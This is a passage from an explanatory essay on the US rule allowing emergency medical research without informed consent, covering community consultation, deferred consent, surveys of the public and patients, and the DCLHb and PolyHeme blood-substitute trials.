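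The restriction to life-threatening conditions also blocks some useful research. A person with a broken leg may be in too much pain to read a consent form, but an ambulance service can't use the exception to test which painkiller works best. *Pain Management Research in Prehospital Settings* argues for changing the rules to allow such trials. In *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*, Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit (2025) report that the present requirements have led some pain researchers to enroll only the most severely ill patients, which can distort the findings.

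Getting consent must also be infeasible, so that researchers can't bypass people who are able to answer. The patient's condition must prevent her from consenting, the treatment must be too urgent to wait for her representative's consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. If an operation has a fairly common complication, for example, researchers can ask patients before surgery whether they would join a trial if it happened to them. The FDA says that in such cases only patients who said yes may take part, so silence excludes a patient, whereas English organ donation law treats it as consent. Researchers in the bleeding trial can't ask in advance because nobody can predict which residents will have a serious accident.

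Taking part must offer each patient the prospect of direct benefit, which guards against using people merely as a means to knowledge. Animal studies and other evidence must suggest that the treatment could help, and its risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and the alternatives. One critic objected that patients have little to gain from a trial if the new treatment might be no better than the old one. The FDA accepted that this is a dilemma for all clinical trials. It replied that the treatment has to be promising, but that doctors would not need a trial if they already knew it worked. Patients who receive only standard care are no worse off than they would have been without the study. In Ruth's trial, for example, the placebo group gets everything an ambulance would normally provide.

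The board must then find that researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception. Without this requirement, they might use unconscious patients because it was quicker or cheaper than finding people who could consent. For instance, if results from stroke patients who are awake also apply to those in a coma, researchers should study the awake patients. But the FDA allows the exception if relying on consenting patients would unduly delay the research. Some European rules may be stricter. *Including Research Subjects without Decision‐Making Capacity Only as Last Resort* compares several of them, including the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights. According to the convention's explanatory report, a lack of capable volunteers is not a good enough reason to study people who cannot consent.

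The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, must also file a separate application with the FDA for emergency research without consent, even if it already has permission to study the same drug in other patients. It cannot add unconscious patients to an ordinary trial through an amendment. If an IRB refuses to approve a study, it must give its reasons in writing. The sponsor must pass these on to the FDA, and to any other investigators and boards it has asked to take part in or review the same study or a very similar one. This prevents a sponsor from hiding one board's refusal while it looks for a more lenient board.

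### At the roadside

A car hits Ruth, and she is unconscious when the ambulance arrives. The trial plan has to define the "therapeutic window", the period in which the drug can still work. In this trial it is an hour, and the IRB has agreed that the crew will spend up to ten minutes of it trying to reach somebody who can speak for her. The FDA does not expect researchers to spend the whole window searching, since a drug of this kind usually does less good the later a patient receives it.

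The crew first looks for a wristband or wallet card that refuses research. If Ruth were awake enough to say no, the crew would have to leave her out, even if she was too confused to give valid consent. So refusing takes less mental capacity than consenting. Brown and his co-authors add that many emergency patients fall somewhere between full capacity and none, and that little is known about how to offer them a chance to object.

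The crew then telephones Ruth's husband, her legally authorised representative under her state's law. If he answers in time, he can consent or refuse on her behalf. The call protects patients from researchers who would treat the exception as permission not to ask. The IRB must approve a form for the husband's consent, even though researchers may rarely use it.

Suppose the husband doesn't answer, but Ruth's sister was cycling with her. State law may not let a sister consent to research, but the crew still has to ask whether she objects. If she does, Ruth stays out of the trial. The sister doesn't have to show that Ruth would have refused, unlike relatives in England who want to displace deemed consent to organ donation. If she doesn't object, Ruth enters the trial without legal consent, because her sister had no power to give it. The rule is meant to protect patients when the only person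 available who knows them lacks legal authority.

If Ruth was cycling alone, the crew enrols her once the ten minutes are up. The investigators must keep a summary of their attempts to reach relatives and make it available to the IRB at the trial's next review. If the board sees few serious attempts, it could require a better procedure before letting the trial continue.

### After enrolment

Ruth wakes up two days later. The hospital must tell her at the earliest feasible opportunity that she is in a trial, what it involves, and that she can leave at any time without losing any care she is entitled to. If she were still unconscious, the hospital would have to tell her husband. If she had died before the hospital reached him, it would still have to tell him if it could.

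The right to leave does little for Ruth, because she had her only dose on the way to hospital. If she leaves, the investigators can't look at her later medical records without her permission, but they keep the data they have already collected. The FDA does not let participants withdraw such data, because removing it might make the results misleading about the drug.

An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial runs. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that giving more people a placebo would be wrong. Other trials often have such committees, but emergency research without consent must have one. An unconscious patient can't refuse a drug after hearing worrying news about it, as a conscious volunteer could, and so depends on someone else to notice the problem.

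After the trial, its sponsor has to tell researchers and the community the results and the demographics of the participants. The FDA recommends doing this within a year and does not think a journal article is enough to inform the public. Disclosure makes it harder to hide a failed trial, and it may keep other researchers from repeating the experiment on more people who can't consent. It also shows whether some groups were overrepresented among the subjects. Brown and colleagues note that trauma trials tend to enrol many patients from ethnic minorities, because serious injuries are often more common in the poorer areas where more of them live.

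### Would the patient have agreed?

None of these conditions requires an IRB to find that Ruth, or most people like her, would have agreed to the trial. The rule therefore does not simply apply hypothetical consent, but the agency's replies to comments show when it thought a patient's likely answer mattered.

One commenter argued that most patients would choose a promising treatment over one that often fails, so excluding people who can't consent would be unethical even if researchers could do the study without them. The FDA disagreed. It ranked a patient's own consent above her representative's, and both above the exception. In its view, researchers should not enrol people without consent when they could reasonably do the study with people who can give it, even if the trial offers patients a real prospect of benefit.

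The FDA gave more weight to a likely refusal. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, pointed out that researchers may fail to get a family's consent because the family has no telephone, or because it distrusts research and refuses. Waiving consent gives the patient with no telephone a chance to take part, but it overrides the family that would have refused. The FDA agreed, and said it would not consider writing a rule that waived consent where people would have refused it.

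The final rule only partly follows this principle. Researchers can still enroll a patient who would have refused but left no sign of it. The FDA encourages researchers to offer wristbands or other ways of opting out, but leaves the decision to each IRB. Adults in England can register a refusal to donate their organs, while Americans who object to emergency research may have no comparable way to record their decision.

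### What community consultation is in law

Ruth's best chance of hearing about the bleeding trial came before it started. Researchers have to consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place and of the community its patients will come from, which may be different. For a trial of treatments for childhood seizures, the second community would include local parents of children with neurological conditions. The representatives can be clergy, local activists, school officials or other interested people, but informing elected politicians is not enough.

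Consultation is meant to show a board what a trial's likely subjects think of it before the board approves it. The researchers should explain that most participants will not give consent and why, describe the risks and expected benefits, and listen to the response. They might do this at public meetings, on call-in radio programmes, or through focus groups and surveys. The rule separately requires public disclosure before the trial begins, which prevents researchers from experimenting on a population in secret. The FDA describes disclosure as one-way communication, but a legal notice would not be enough for this either.

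The IRB must consider what people say during community consultation, but the IRB decides whether to approve the study. Under FDA guidance, community consultation is not "community consent", and a community cannot consent on behalf of its members.

Consultation does not give the community a veto. Under the guidance, an IRB that approves a study despite opposition from part of the community should record the opposition and its reasons for approving the study. The board can also ask for changes, or exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, if researchers can identify its members. If the objections are strenuous, it may decide that the study should not take place in that community. Low attendance at consultation meetings does not show that nobody objects, so the board should not treat it as approval.

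Several commenters on the draft rule asked the FDA to override state and local laws that might obstruct emergency research. The agency refused, partly because doing so would contradict the rule's reliance on community norms. A state can therefore forbid such trials by legislation, which gives communities a way to get the binding say that consultation meetings do not offer.

The rule does not require the community to agree to the research, but some institutions describe it as if it did. Michigan State University's *Special Considerations* (2006) says that through consultation and disclosure "in essence the community 'consents'", although the university does not allow emergency research without consent from the patient or a representative. WCG, a commercial research review company, says the exception applies when the community is aware of the research and "agrees the study can be done".

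The guidance from the review board at UT Health San Antonio is easier to defend. Under it, a study approved in principle will probably go ahead if consultation shows "a positive consensus in the community". An IRB can refuse trials that lack public support, so this may be a stricter local policy rather than a misreading of the rule. But even a real consensus would not be consent from Ruth, who may not have attended a meeting or known about one.

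### Asking afterwards

Many other countries use deferred consent, which means that researchers enrol an emergency patient first and seek consent afterwards. According to a review by Fitzpatrick and her co-authors, this is legal in Canada, the United Kingdom, parts of Australasia and about half the countries of the European Union. In 2013 the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' organisations, set out when researchers may enrol an emergency patient without consent. There must be no time to obtain it, an ethics committee must have approved the plan, and researchers must seek consent from the patient or a legal representative as soon as possible.

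*FLUid management and InDividualized resuscitation in Sepsis (FLUIDS)*, the plan for a Dutch trial, shows how deferred consent can work. Patients enter the study when they arrive at the emergency department. Whenever possible, a researcher tells the patient or her representative about the study, and excludes her if either refuses verbally. The team asks for written consent later. A patient who is awake can therefore stay out of the trial, but she has to object while she is seriously ill.

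The main difference from the American rule is that, under deferred consent, researchers afterwards ask the patient to agree to both her continued participation and the use of data they have already collected. An American hospital has to inform Ruth and let her leave, but it does not need her agreement, and she cannot withdraw her earlier data. Deferred consent can give patients more control over their information, but it may bias the results if the people who refuse differ from those who agree.

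Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research*, argue that deferred consent preserves autonomy and that approaching relatives in the first shock of an emergency may be inappropriate or harmful. The FDA rejected deferred consent in 1996, reasoning that people can't meaningfully consent to a treatment they had no opportunity to prevent. But this objection doesn't apply to follow-up visits or the use of data, which a patient can still refuse when researchers ask her.

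*Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials* reports that 11 per cent of patients in one sepsis trial died before anyone asked for consent. When this happens, relatives may never learn that the patient was in a study, according to *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)*.

Patients and families who find out about enrolment without consent mostly seem to accept it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of attitudes to deferred consent, most of which asked patients. They concluded that people find it most acceptable when the research carries little risk, the time for treatment is short and the patient might benefit. The studies measured attitudes too differently for the reviewers to tell which features of a trial explained the differences in support.

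More recent evidence comes from a trial with much higher stakes, in which Dutch researchers assigned people in cardiac arrest either to conventional resuscitation or to a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of survivors and relatives. Of the 32 people who replied, 26 supported enrolling patients without prior consent and three disagreed. Bereaved relatives were no more critical than survivors, though the researchers had expected them to be.

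This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the people who received a questionnaire had already signed a consent form for follow-up research, so the study probably missed those who were angriest about the trial. The replies also suggest that a hospital that informs a family as early as possible may need to do so again some weeks later. Eussen and colleagues found that some respondents did not remember hearing about the trial, and relatives explained that the shock of a resuscitation makes it hard to take anything in. Respondents appreciated receiving information later, when the worst of the distress had passed.

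### Should the clinician decide case by case?

An IRB approves a trial months before anyone knows who its patients will be. Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025) argue in *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research* that this approval permits a clinician to enrol patients without consent but does not oblige her to enrol every patient who qualifies, and that she should also judge whether using the exception is appropriate for each patient.

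Sahan and colleagues give HEAT-PPCI as an example of what to avoid. This British trial, published in 2014, compared two widely used anti-clotting drugs in people having heart attacks. The investigators aimed to enrol every eligible patient and ask for consent later, under the slogan "Every Patient, Every Time". They had a good reason to include everyone, because researchers often fail to approach women, members of ethnic minorities and people who are frail or poor, which makes results less reliable for those groups. But critics at a cardiology conference accused them of experimenting on people without permission. Sahan and colleagues think the investigators treated approval of the study as permission to enrol every eligible patient without asking first.

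They contrast this with an imaginary doctor, Ken, who is running an approved trial of a treatment for head injuries. Two patients arrive unconscious, and Ken can't reach anyone who knows them. One is a frail woman of 75, and he is unsure how she would cope with the new treatment. The other is a man of 19 with signs of a developmental disorder, and Ken is reluctant to enter him in an experiment without talking to his parents. Both meet the trial's criteria, but Ken gives them standard care instead. Sahan and colleagues think he acted reasonably and treated his patients as individuals.

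Sahan and colleagues' proposal goes further than an earlier defence of emergency research by the bioethicist Emily Largent and others. Largent's group argued that most people in an emergency want above all to survive, so a reasonable person would agree to a trial whose risks and benefits were close enough to those of ordinary care. Researchers would also have to check that the trial did not conflict with the patient's known preferences. Sahan and colleagues reply that such checks catch only signs listed in advance, such as a wristband or an order not to resuscitate, while a clinician may notice other signs or have a general sense that the patient or her family would object.

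But Ken's judgement may not protect his patients. If experts do not know which treatment is better, he has no good evidence that standard care is safer for the frail woman, and by leaving her out he may deny her the better treatment. If many doctors do the same, nobody will learn how the treatment affects frail people. A doctor who senses that a patient would object is also making a prediction about a stranger in seconds, and it could easily reflect the patient's age, race or disability more than her beliefs.

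Sahan and colleagues accept that clinicians need good reasons for excluding people, especially those from groups that trials often leave out, and that these reasons are hard to specify in advance. They also admit their proposal might not change who gets enrolled. They care more about whether the clinician has thought about each patient as a person, and expect this to increase public trust.

The proposal is safer because it lets clinicians keep patients out of a trial but not enrol people whom the rules exclude. A patient whom Ken keeps out receives the care she would have had without the trial. The greater danger is a pattern of exclusions that nobody notices. If clinicians recorded a brief reason for each exclusion, the IRB could check whether they were responding to individual patients or routinely passing over the old and the disabled.

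## How well community consultation has protected patients

The people researchers consulted about the bleeding trial could not consent for Ruth, the unconscious cyclist, but their answers can be used to predict what she and the other patients would say. Researchers can check the prediction by comparing the people they consulted with the patients they enrolled, and by asking those patients what they think.

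### Four questions about the same research

Most American investigators consult the public at least partly through surveys. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15,958 pages that investigators had sent to the FDA since the rule took effect. They found surveys from 27 trials, answered by 42,448 people, nearly all of them in the United States. Investigators had telephoned about four in ten of these people at random and approached the rest in other ways, such as at community meetings and fairs.

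The surveys asked four kinds of question, though not every survey asked all four:

| What investigators asked people to accept | Answers | Yes | No | Neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the trial in their community | 14,267 | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Being enrolled themselves | 34,671 | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| Having a family member enrolled | 6,428 | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| Emergency research without consent in principle | 16,995 | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% |

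Depending on which survey answers they cite, a sponsor could report that 87 per cent of the public approves of such research and an opponent that only 58 per cent does. Some of the differences between answers make sense, since a person can think her city should host a trial and still hope to stay out of it. It is harder to explain why far more people accept a trial in their community than accept the principle behind it. Some researchers have suggested that people approve of community trials because they don't want to deprive others of a new treatment. But Feldman and colleagues point out that rejecting the principle would also deprive others of the treatment.

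The wording may explain part of the gap, because only the question about a particular trial describes an emergency and a promising treatment. The gap also seems to depend on how investigators found people. Among those they telephoned at random, 70 per cent would accept being enrolled and 68 per cent accepted the principle. Among the others, the figures were 75 and 54 per cent.

Even questions of the same kind were worded differently. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be in the study, and others asked whether they would "be okay with being included". Many people are okay with things they do not want. Hospitals in the same trial often used different wording, so a board cannot easily tell whether one community is more doubtful than another.

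Investigators also have to decide how to count people with no opinion. *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports that 92 per cent of 789 people agreed with or were indifferent to a trial of sedatives, without prior consent, in patients who need a breathing tube. If Feldman and colleagues had counted neutral and missing answers as approval, support for the principle would have risen from 58 to 75 per cent.

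*Public Deliberation as a Novel Method for an Exception From Informed Consent* describes a more informative way to consult communities. Researchers held eight sessions with 102 people from communities where many children suffer serious injuries, explained a planned trial in injured children, and offered three ways of running it. Fifty-five per cent wanted doctors to try to reach a parent first and to enrol the child without consent only if that failed. Another 32 per cent would have let doctors enrol children without trying to reach a parent, and 13 per cent would have required written consent. A yes-or-no question could have shown that most people accepted enrolment without consent, but not that most of those who accepted it wanted doctors to try to reach a parent first.

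The question about being enrolled oneself is the most relevant for predicting what Ruth would say. But even from a perfect survey, the board could learn only how many patients were likely to object, not which ones. By 2019 more than 45,000 people had taken part in trials under the exception. If 16 per cent of them would have refused, as in the surveys, that is about 7,000 people. The true number of unwilling participants should be lower, because some patients or relatives gave consent and the rule excludes people who manage to object. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough.

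### The people who answered and the people enrolled

The people who answered the surveys differed considerably from the patients in race and sex. African Americans made up 16.7 per cent of those surveyed in the United States, but 29.3 per cent of the American patients whose race was recorded. Men made up 42.9 per cent of those surveyed and 65.6 per cent of patients.

This matters more because groups with more African Americans or more men were less supportive. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of men in a group, the odds that its members would accept enrolment for themselves fell by 16 per cent. For the same rise in the share of African Americans, the odds of accepting the principle fell by about 30 per cent. The link between race and accepting enrolment for oneself was weaker and could have been due to chance.

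A rough calculation shows how far off the forecast could be, assuming that these patterns hold and that the surveys behind each figure had the average mix of respondents. If the surveys had included the same proportion of men as the trials, the share of people willing to be enrolled would fall from 73 to about 65 per cent. If they had included the same proportion of African Americans, approval of the principle would fall from 58 to about 47 per cent. A board could therefore find majority support for the principle in a survey when it might not have that support among the people it was about to enrol.

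These estimates could be wrong because most investigators reported only totals for each group they surveyed. Feldman and colleagues could therefore see that groups with more men were less supportive, but not whether the men were the ones who objected. Investigators could have reduced the problem by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented people. None did this for race. Some did it for sex, but they matched their results to the general population, which is about half male, rather than to the patients they expected.

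Some of the mismatch between the people surveyed and the patients is hard to avoid. Investigators cannot identify in advance who will be shot or have a cardiac arrest, and a survey of a whole county will not match the smaller group who do. But African Americans made up only 17.5 per cent of the people surveyed by methods other than random telephone calls, even though investigators had deliberately contacted African American organisations in many cases.

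### A seizure trial that checked its forecast

The best direct test comes from PediDOSE, an American trial in children whom paramedics see having a seizure. It compares two ways of choosing a dose of the drug midazolam: the usual method, based on the child's weight, and a simpler one, based on age. Before enrolling anyone, each of the 20 sites had to survey at least 100 people from families in its emergency department and interview ten parents. *Measuring the efficacy of community consultation* (Johnson, Riches and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting 2,451 surveys and 206 interviews with the first 14 months of the trial.

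White people made up 61 per cent of survey respondents and 70 per cent of interviewees, but only 29 per cent of the enrolled children. The researchers did not know the race of 28 per cent of the children. Among the rest, 41 per cent were white and 45 per cent were black, but only 15 per cent of survey respondents were black. So two decades after the rule took effect, a carefully planned consultation still missed many of the families most likely to be affected.

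The researchers then interviewed 18 parents of enrolled children and found that the consultation had predicted most of their concerns. Both the parents and the people consulted talked about the value of the research, their wish to make decisions for their children, and their mixed feelings about trusting doctors. When asked whether they would have agreed if there had been time, one parent was undecided and none said no.

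But the consultation had missed some parents' confusion about what had happened. One parent thought "research" meant the laboratory tests that doctors had run on her child. Another asked what the interviewer meant by "enroll", and some did not remember that their child was in a study. People calmly considering an imaginary seizure have no reason to confuse treatment with research. The people consulted also worried about allergic reactions and dosing errors, while the parents of enrolled children remembered the terror of watching the seizure and their relief when it stopped.

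The parents' answers could help researchers decide when to tell families about a study. Several wanted to hear about it sooner, once the child was stable but before leaving hospital. One parent, who had assumed the treatment was standard practice, would have liked the paramedics to mention the study at the time.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show that the forecast was right. The researchers contacted 101 parents who had agreed to a later call, but most did not take part. The interviewees came from only six sites, and all had agreed to keep their child in the trial. Another 140 parents, about 7 per cent of those eligible, had withdrawn their children, and two had complained to hospital staff. These parents were the most likely to say they would have refused, and the researchers interviewed none of them.

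The 7 per cent does not measure how often the forecast was wrong either. A parent who would have agreed to the drug might withdraw because she does not want researchers to use her child's records, and a parent who would have refused it might see no point in withdrawing once the child has had it.

### Patients who learned afterwards

Larger surveys of people already enrolled have found little objection to being included in the trials, but more to the lack of consent. *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research* (Scicluna, Biros and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 317 patients and relatives in the Established Status Epilepticus Treatment Trial (ESETT), which compared three drugs for prolonged seizures that the usual medicine had failed to stop. Only 10 per cent disagreed that they were glad to have been included, but 27 per cent disagreed with enrolment without prior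 consent. This disagreement was more common among black participants (36 per cent) than white participants (23 per cent).

So at least 17 per cent of the respondents objected to being enrolled without consent, although they did not regret being in the trial. Like Pallikkathayil's colleague with the book, they wanted to be asked first. A board that asked the public only whether they would be glad to receive the treatment would miss this objection.

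The other survey followed the Prehospital Air Medical Plasma (PAMPer) trial, which found that giving plasma to bleeding patients in air ambulances lowered the death rate by 9.8 percentage points. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, tried to telephone all 169 patients from the Pittsburgh site, or their relatives, typically more than three years after enrolment. They completed 93 interviews, covering 70 patients. Ninety per cent of respondents were glad about the enrolment.

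The organisers of the Pittsburgh trial had publicised it on the radio, in newspapers and on YouTube, put up flyers, and telephoned people in the areas where it would take place. None of the 93 respondents remembered hearing about it beforehand, and none had known that they could ask for a bracelet refusing to take part. Eight (8.6 per cent) said they would have opted out if they had known. Some people may have forgotten the publicity, since it had ended about six years earlier and nearly half didn't remember the enrolment. But the right to opt out does not seem to have protected these eight, because people can use it only if they have heard of it.

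Campwala and colleagues also asked people for their views three times, first without mentioning the trial's results, then after explaining that plasma had saved lives, and finally on the supposition that it had made no difference or done harm:

| Respondents who accepted enrolment without consent | Before hearing the result | After hearing that plasma saved lives | If plasma had not helped |
|---|---|---|---|
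| For themselves or their relative | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| For the trial in general | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

Most people approved of the decision however it turned out, but some judged it by the outcome. This is a problem for anyone who uses later approval to show that patients would have agreed at the time, because the ambulance crew had to decide before anyone knew whether plasma would work. A successful trial will tend to make the original forecast look better than it was, and a failed one will tend to make it look worse.

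Consultation is easier when researchers can find the likely patients in advance. *Use Caution When Leveraging Exception from Informed Consent Rule* (2023) describes how Catherine Ross and her colleagues prepared for a trial of adrenaline for children whose blood pressure suddenly drops in intensive care. Because these children are already in hospital, the team could speak to families personally and give them a chance to opt out. When it consulted 60 families, 91 per cent found enrolment without consent at least somewhat acceptable, but some wanted more time to decide, so the team changed its plan to have staff go back to them. Such conversations reach the people at risk in a way that a radio announcement does not, but they would be impractical for an emergency that hardly any patients will have.

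### The dead cannot answer

Patients who died in a trial cannot say whether they would have agreed to it. By the time of the PAMPer survey, 41 of the 169 Pittsburgh patients had died, and the researchers interviewed relatives of only nine. These relatives were about as supportive as the relatives of survivors, but the group was too small to rule out a large difference. Seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss.

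The gap was larger in the Dutch cardiac arrest trial. Eussen and colleagues report that 57 of the 88 patients at the participating hospitals had died before anyone could ask for consent. The researchers could approach only eight of those 57 families, mostly because they lacked contact details. Three of the 17 survivors were too disabled to complete the questionnaire. The high approval rate in the Dutch survey is therefore weak evidence about the views of patients with the worst outcomes.

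Relatives can speak for patients who have died, but may not know what they would have wanted. *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research* reports a survey of 208 patients and their representatives, who often disagreed about whether the patient would want to join a study. A rapid review by Mahon (2026) found that people generally accept deferred consent and similar arrangements in emergency research. This is good evidence about people who can answer a survey. It may also hold for patients who died, but there is no way to check.

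### The first trial under the rule

The first trial under the new rule ended with many more deaths in the treated group. The FDA approved the trial on 21 November 1996, less than three weeks after the rule took effect. The company Baxter tested diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb), a fluid that carries oxygen as blood does, in patients who were in shock from severe bleeding. Hospitals gave these patients the usual care plus either DCLHb or a salt solution.

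Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues (1999), in *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock*, report on the 98 patients who received either DCLHb or a salt solution. Within 28 days, 24 of the 52 given DCLHb had died (46 per cent), compared with 8 of the 46 given the salt solution (17 per cent). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Most of the deaths occurred within the first two days.

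The independent data monitoring committee stopped the DCLHb trial. Lewis, Berry and colleagues (2001) report in *Monitoring a clinical trial conducted under the food and drug administration regulations* that a review of individual deaths revealed the imbalance before the first planned analysis of the data. Twenty-four days later, the committee recommended suspending enrolment. Further analysis confirmed the excess deaths but did not explain them, and the trial ended with 112 patients instead of the planned 850. If the same death rates had continued to the planned end, about 120 more people would have died in the DCLHb group than in the other group.

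Consent from patients and their relatives gave no sign that the treatment might be harmful. Only six patients had joined with prior consent, either their own or a representative's. Sloan, Koenigsberg and Houghton (1999), in *The informed consent process and the use of the exception*, report that investigators later sought consent to continue for 89 patients and obtained it for 87. The paper treats this as a sign that people accepted the new procedure, and perhaps they did. But relatives answered about a day after enrolment on average, when most of them could not have known that the fluid, which seemed promising, might be killing people.

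Feldman and colleagues found no community surveys from the trial in the FDA's files, but a survey would hardly have helped, since the public could not have known of a danger that neither the company nor the agency had foreseen. The requirement for earlier evidence that a treatment could help did not stop this one from being tested. The committee protected later patients by counting deaths, which did not depend on what anyone had predicted or approved.

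*A Census of Clinical Trials* (Snyder and Merz, 2022) identified 68 full-scale emergency trials that had finished under the exception. Thirty had stopped early, 17 of them at least partly because the treatment looked useless or unsafe, and only one because the new treatment was clearly better. In a much larger collection of registered trials, only 12 per cent had ended early, mostly because they could not find enough patients. The high rate among emergency trials may show that monitoring committees are doing their job in a difficult field. It also suggests that researchers tend to be too hopeful about the treatments they describe to the public, and the PAMPer survey indicates that people's approval partly depends on the treatment working.

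### PolyHeme and the blood in the hospital

In March 2003 the FDA approved a trial of another blood substitute, PolyHeme, made by Northfield Laboratories. In the ambulance, bleeding patients received either PolyHeme or a salt solution. At the hospital, patients who had started on the salt solution received ordinary blood if they needed it. The others kept receiving PolyHeme instead of blood, up to six units in the first 12 hours. Staff were supposed to seek consent once patients arrived, but patients stayed in the trial unless somebody formally withdrew them.

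The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson did not object to the ambulance stage of the PolyHeme trial, because ambulances did not carry blood and a salt solution can't replace lost oxygen-carrying cells. But the exception to informed consent applies only if the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The three argued that it therefore ceased to apply once suitable blood was available in the hospital, and that doctors then needed actual consent to give PolyHeme instead. They accepted that comparing PolyHeme with blood was good science, but thought it should be done only in patients who had agreed to it.

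They also wondered why the hospital stage lasted 12 hours, since patients in the participating cities usually reached a hospital within one. A long wait for blood is more typical of a battlefield. If that was the reason for the design, patients were running an extra risk mainly to benefit soldiers rather than themselves or their communities.

Northfield replied that blood is not always satisfactory, because patients who receive transfusions have more organ failure, which PolyHeme might avoid. Critics answered that badly injured people need more blood and are also more likely to suffer organ failure, so the transfusions may not be the cause. PolyHeme also lacks the clotting factors that help stop bleeding.

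Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, traces the dispute to 1998 FDA guidance, which counted an existing treatment as unproven or unsatisfactory if experts did not know whether the new one was at least as good. The trial was probably allowed by that standard. But Stonecipher points out that nearly every treatment could be improved, so the requirement has almost no force under this reading. This seems right, because researchers also need that uncertainty to justify a trial when patients can consent, and the exception was supposed to require something more.

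Some review boards noticed the problem and refused to approve the study, which protected the patients at their own hospitals. Kipnis and his co-authors could not confirm that anyone had told the FDA or the other boards about these refusals, as the rule requires. They wrote to Northfield's chief executive, who disagreed with them, and could not get a list of the boards in time to contact them directly, so they published an open letter. Grassley (2006), the chairman of the US Senate Finance Committee, sent it to the head of the FDA on 17 March 2006 and asked the agency to address its arguments. By then four of the 31 participating institutions had suspended recruitment. The others carried on, and The Scientist's *Controversial blood trial continues* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that the trial had enrolled more than 655 of its planned 720 patients.

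Community consultation did not prevent any of this, although Feldman and colleagues count 2,993 survey responses for Northfield's trial, one of the larger totals in their review. Members of the public can say whether they would want a blood substitute in an ambulance, but they are unlikely to compare a 12-hour hospital protocol with the wording of a federal regulation. The review boards and the FDA were responsible for doing that, and most of them allowed the trial. A monitoring committee could not have made up for their mistake, because it watches for harm and cannot supply missing consent.

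*Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports that 13.4 per cent of patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the other patients. With 714 patients, this difference could be due to chance. The paper, whose authors included Northfield's chief executive, concludes that PolyHeme's benefits outweigh its risks when blood is needed but unavailable.

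The trial was a poor test of that claim. The median journey to hospital took 26 minutes, and *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a review of blood substitutes, argues that this was unlike the remote places where PolyHeme would be most useful. *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* reports that the FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009 and that Northfield filed for bankruptcy. But the critics' objection would have held even if PolyHeme had saved lives, because patients in hospital went without an effective treatment for the sake of an experiment that neither they nor their families had agreed to.

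### Trials that are hard to find

Under the rule, publicity is meant to compensate for missing consent, yet it is surprisingly hard to find out which trials have used the rule. Feldman and colleagues found 41 trials in the FDA's files up to October 2017. Snyder and Merz searched more widely and had found 105 by April 2022, including some that were still being planned or had never enrolled anyone. Of the 77 they counted as complete, 63 had finished by the end of 2016, so the earlier reviews must have missed many. The published version of their census raised the total to 110.

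Snyder and Merz looked for the trials by searching medical databases and the web, checking earlier reviews, and writing to 99 authors and investigators. About a third did not reply, and one response was hostile. An ordinary resident who wanted to know whether a local hospital was running such a trial would be unlikely to do all this.

The FDA's files also contain little about the consultations. The agency requires investigators to submit evidence that they informed the public, but not evidence of what the public said. Investigators in 14 of the 41 trials submitted no survey results. One of these teams had surveyed 2,079 people and published the answers in a journal, but had not submitted them to the FDA. More than half of the pages that Feldman and colleagues read were not online, and they had to request the full set in person. Journal articles often omit this information too. *Ethics of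 Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Research* (2018) describes a review in which fewer than half of the studies reported their community consultation and public disclosure.

Feldman and colleagues recommend that the FDA require investigators to submit individual survey answers in a standard format and to record any changes they made to a trial because of community concerns. Researchers could then see whether the people most likely to become patients object more often than their neighbours, and how often consultation changes a trial. Ross's team changed its plans after listening to families, but nobody knows how many other teams have done the same.

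## Predicting what people would decide, with and without AI

Community consultation uses some people's answers to forecast what others would say. Substituted judgment relies on a forecast of what a particular patient would choose. The person who makes it, usually a relative, is called a surrogate, and researchers have tested how often surrogates are right.

### How often relatives are right

An unconscious patient cannot confirm a surrogate's answer, so researchers describe imaginary emergencies to people who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the replies. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68 per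 cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin if the only options are to accept or refuse a treatment.

Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the relatives whom state law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either. It is less clear whether discussing treatment beforehand makes a difference. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it did not. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review with a median agreement rate of 71 per cent, includes a 1994 study that found surrogates were considerably more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences.

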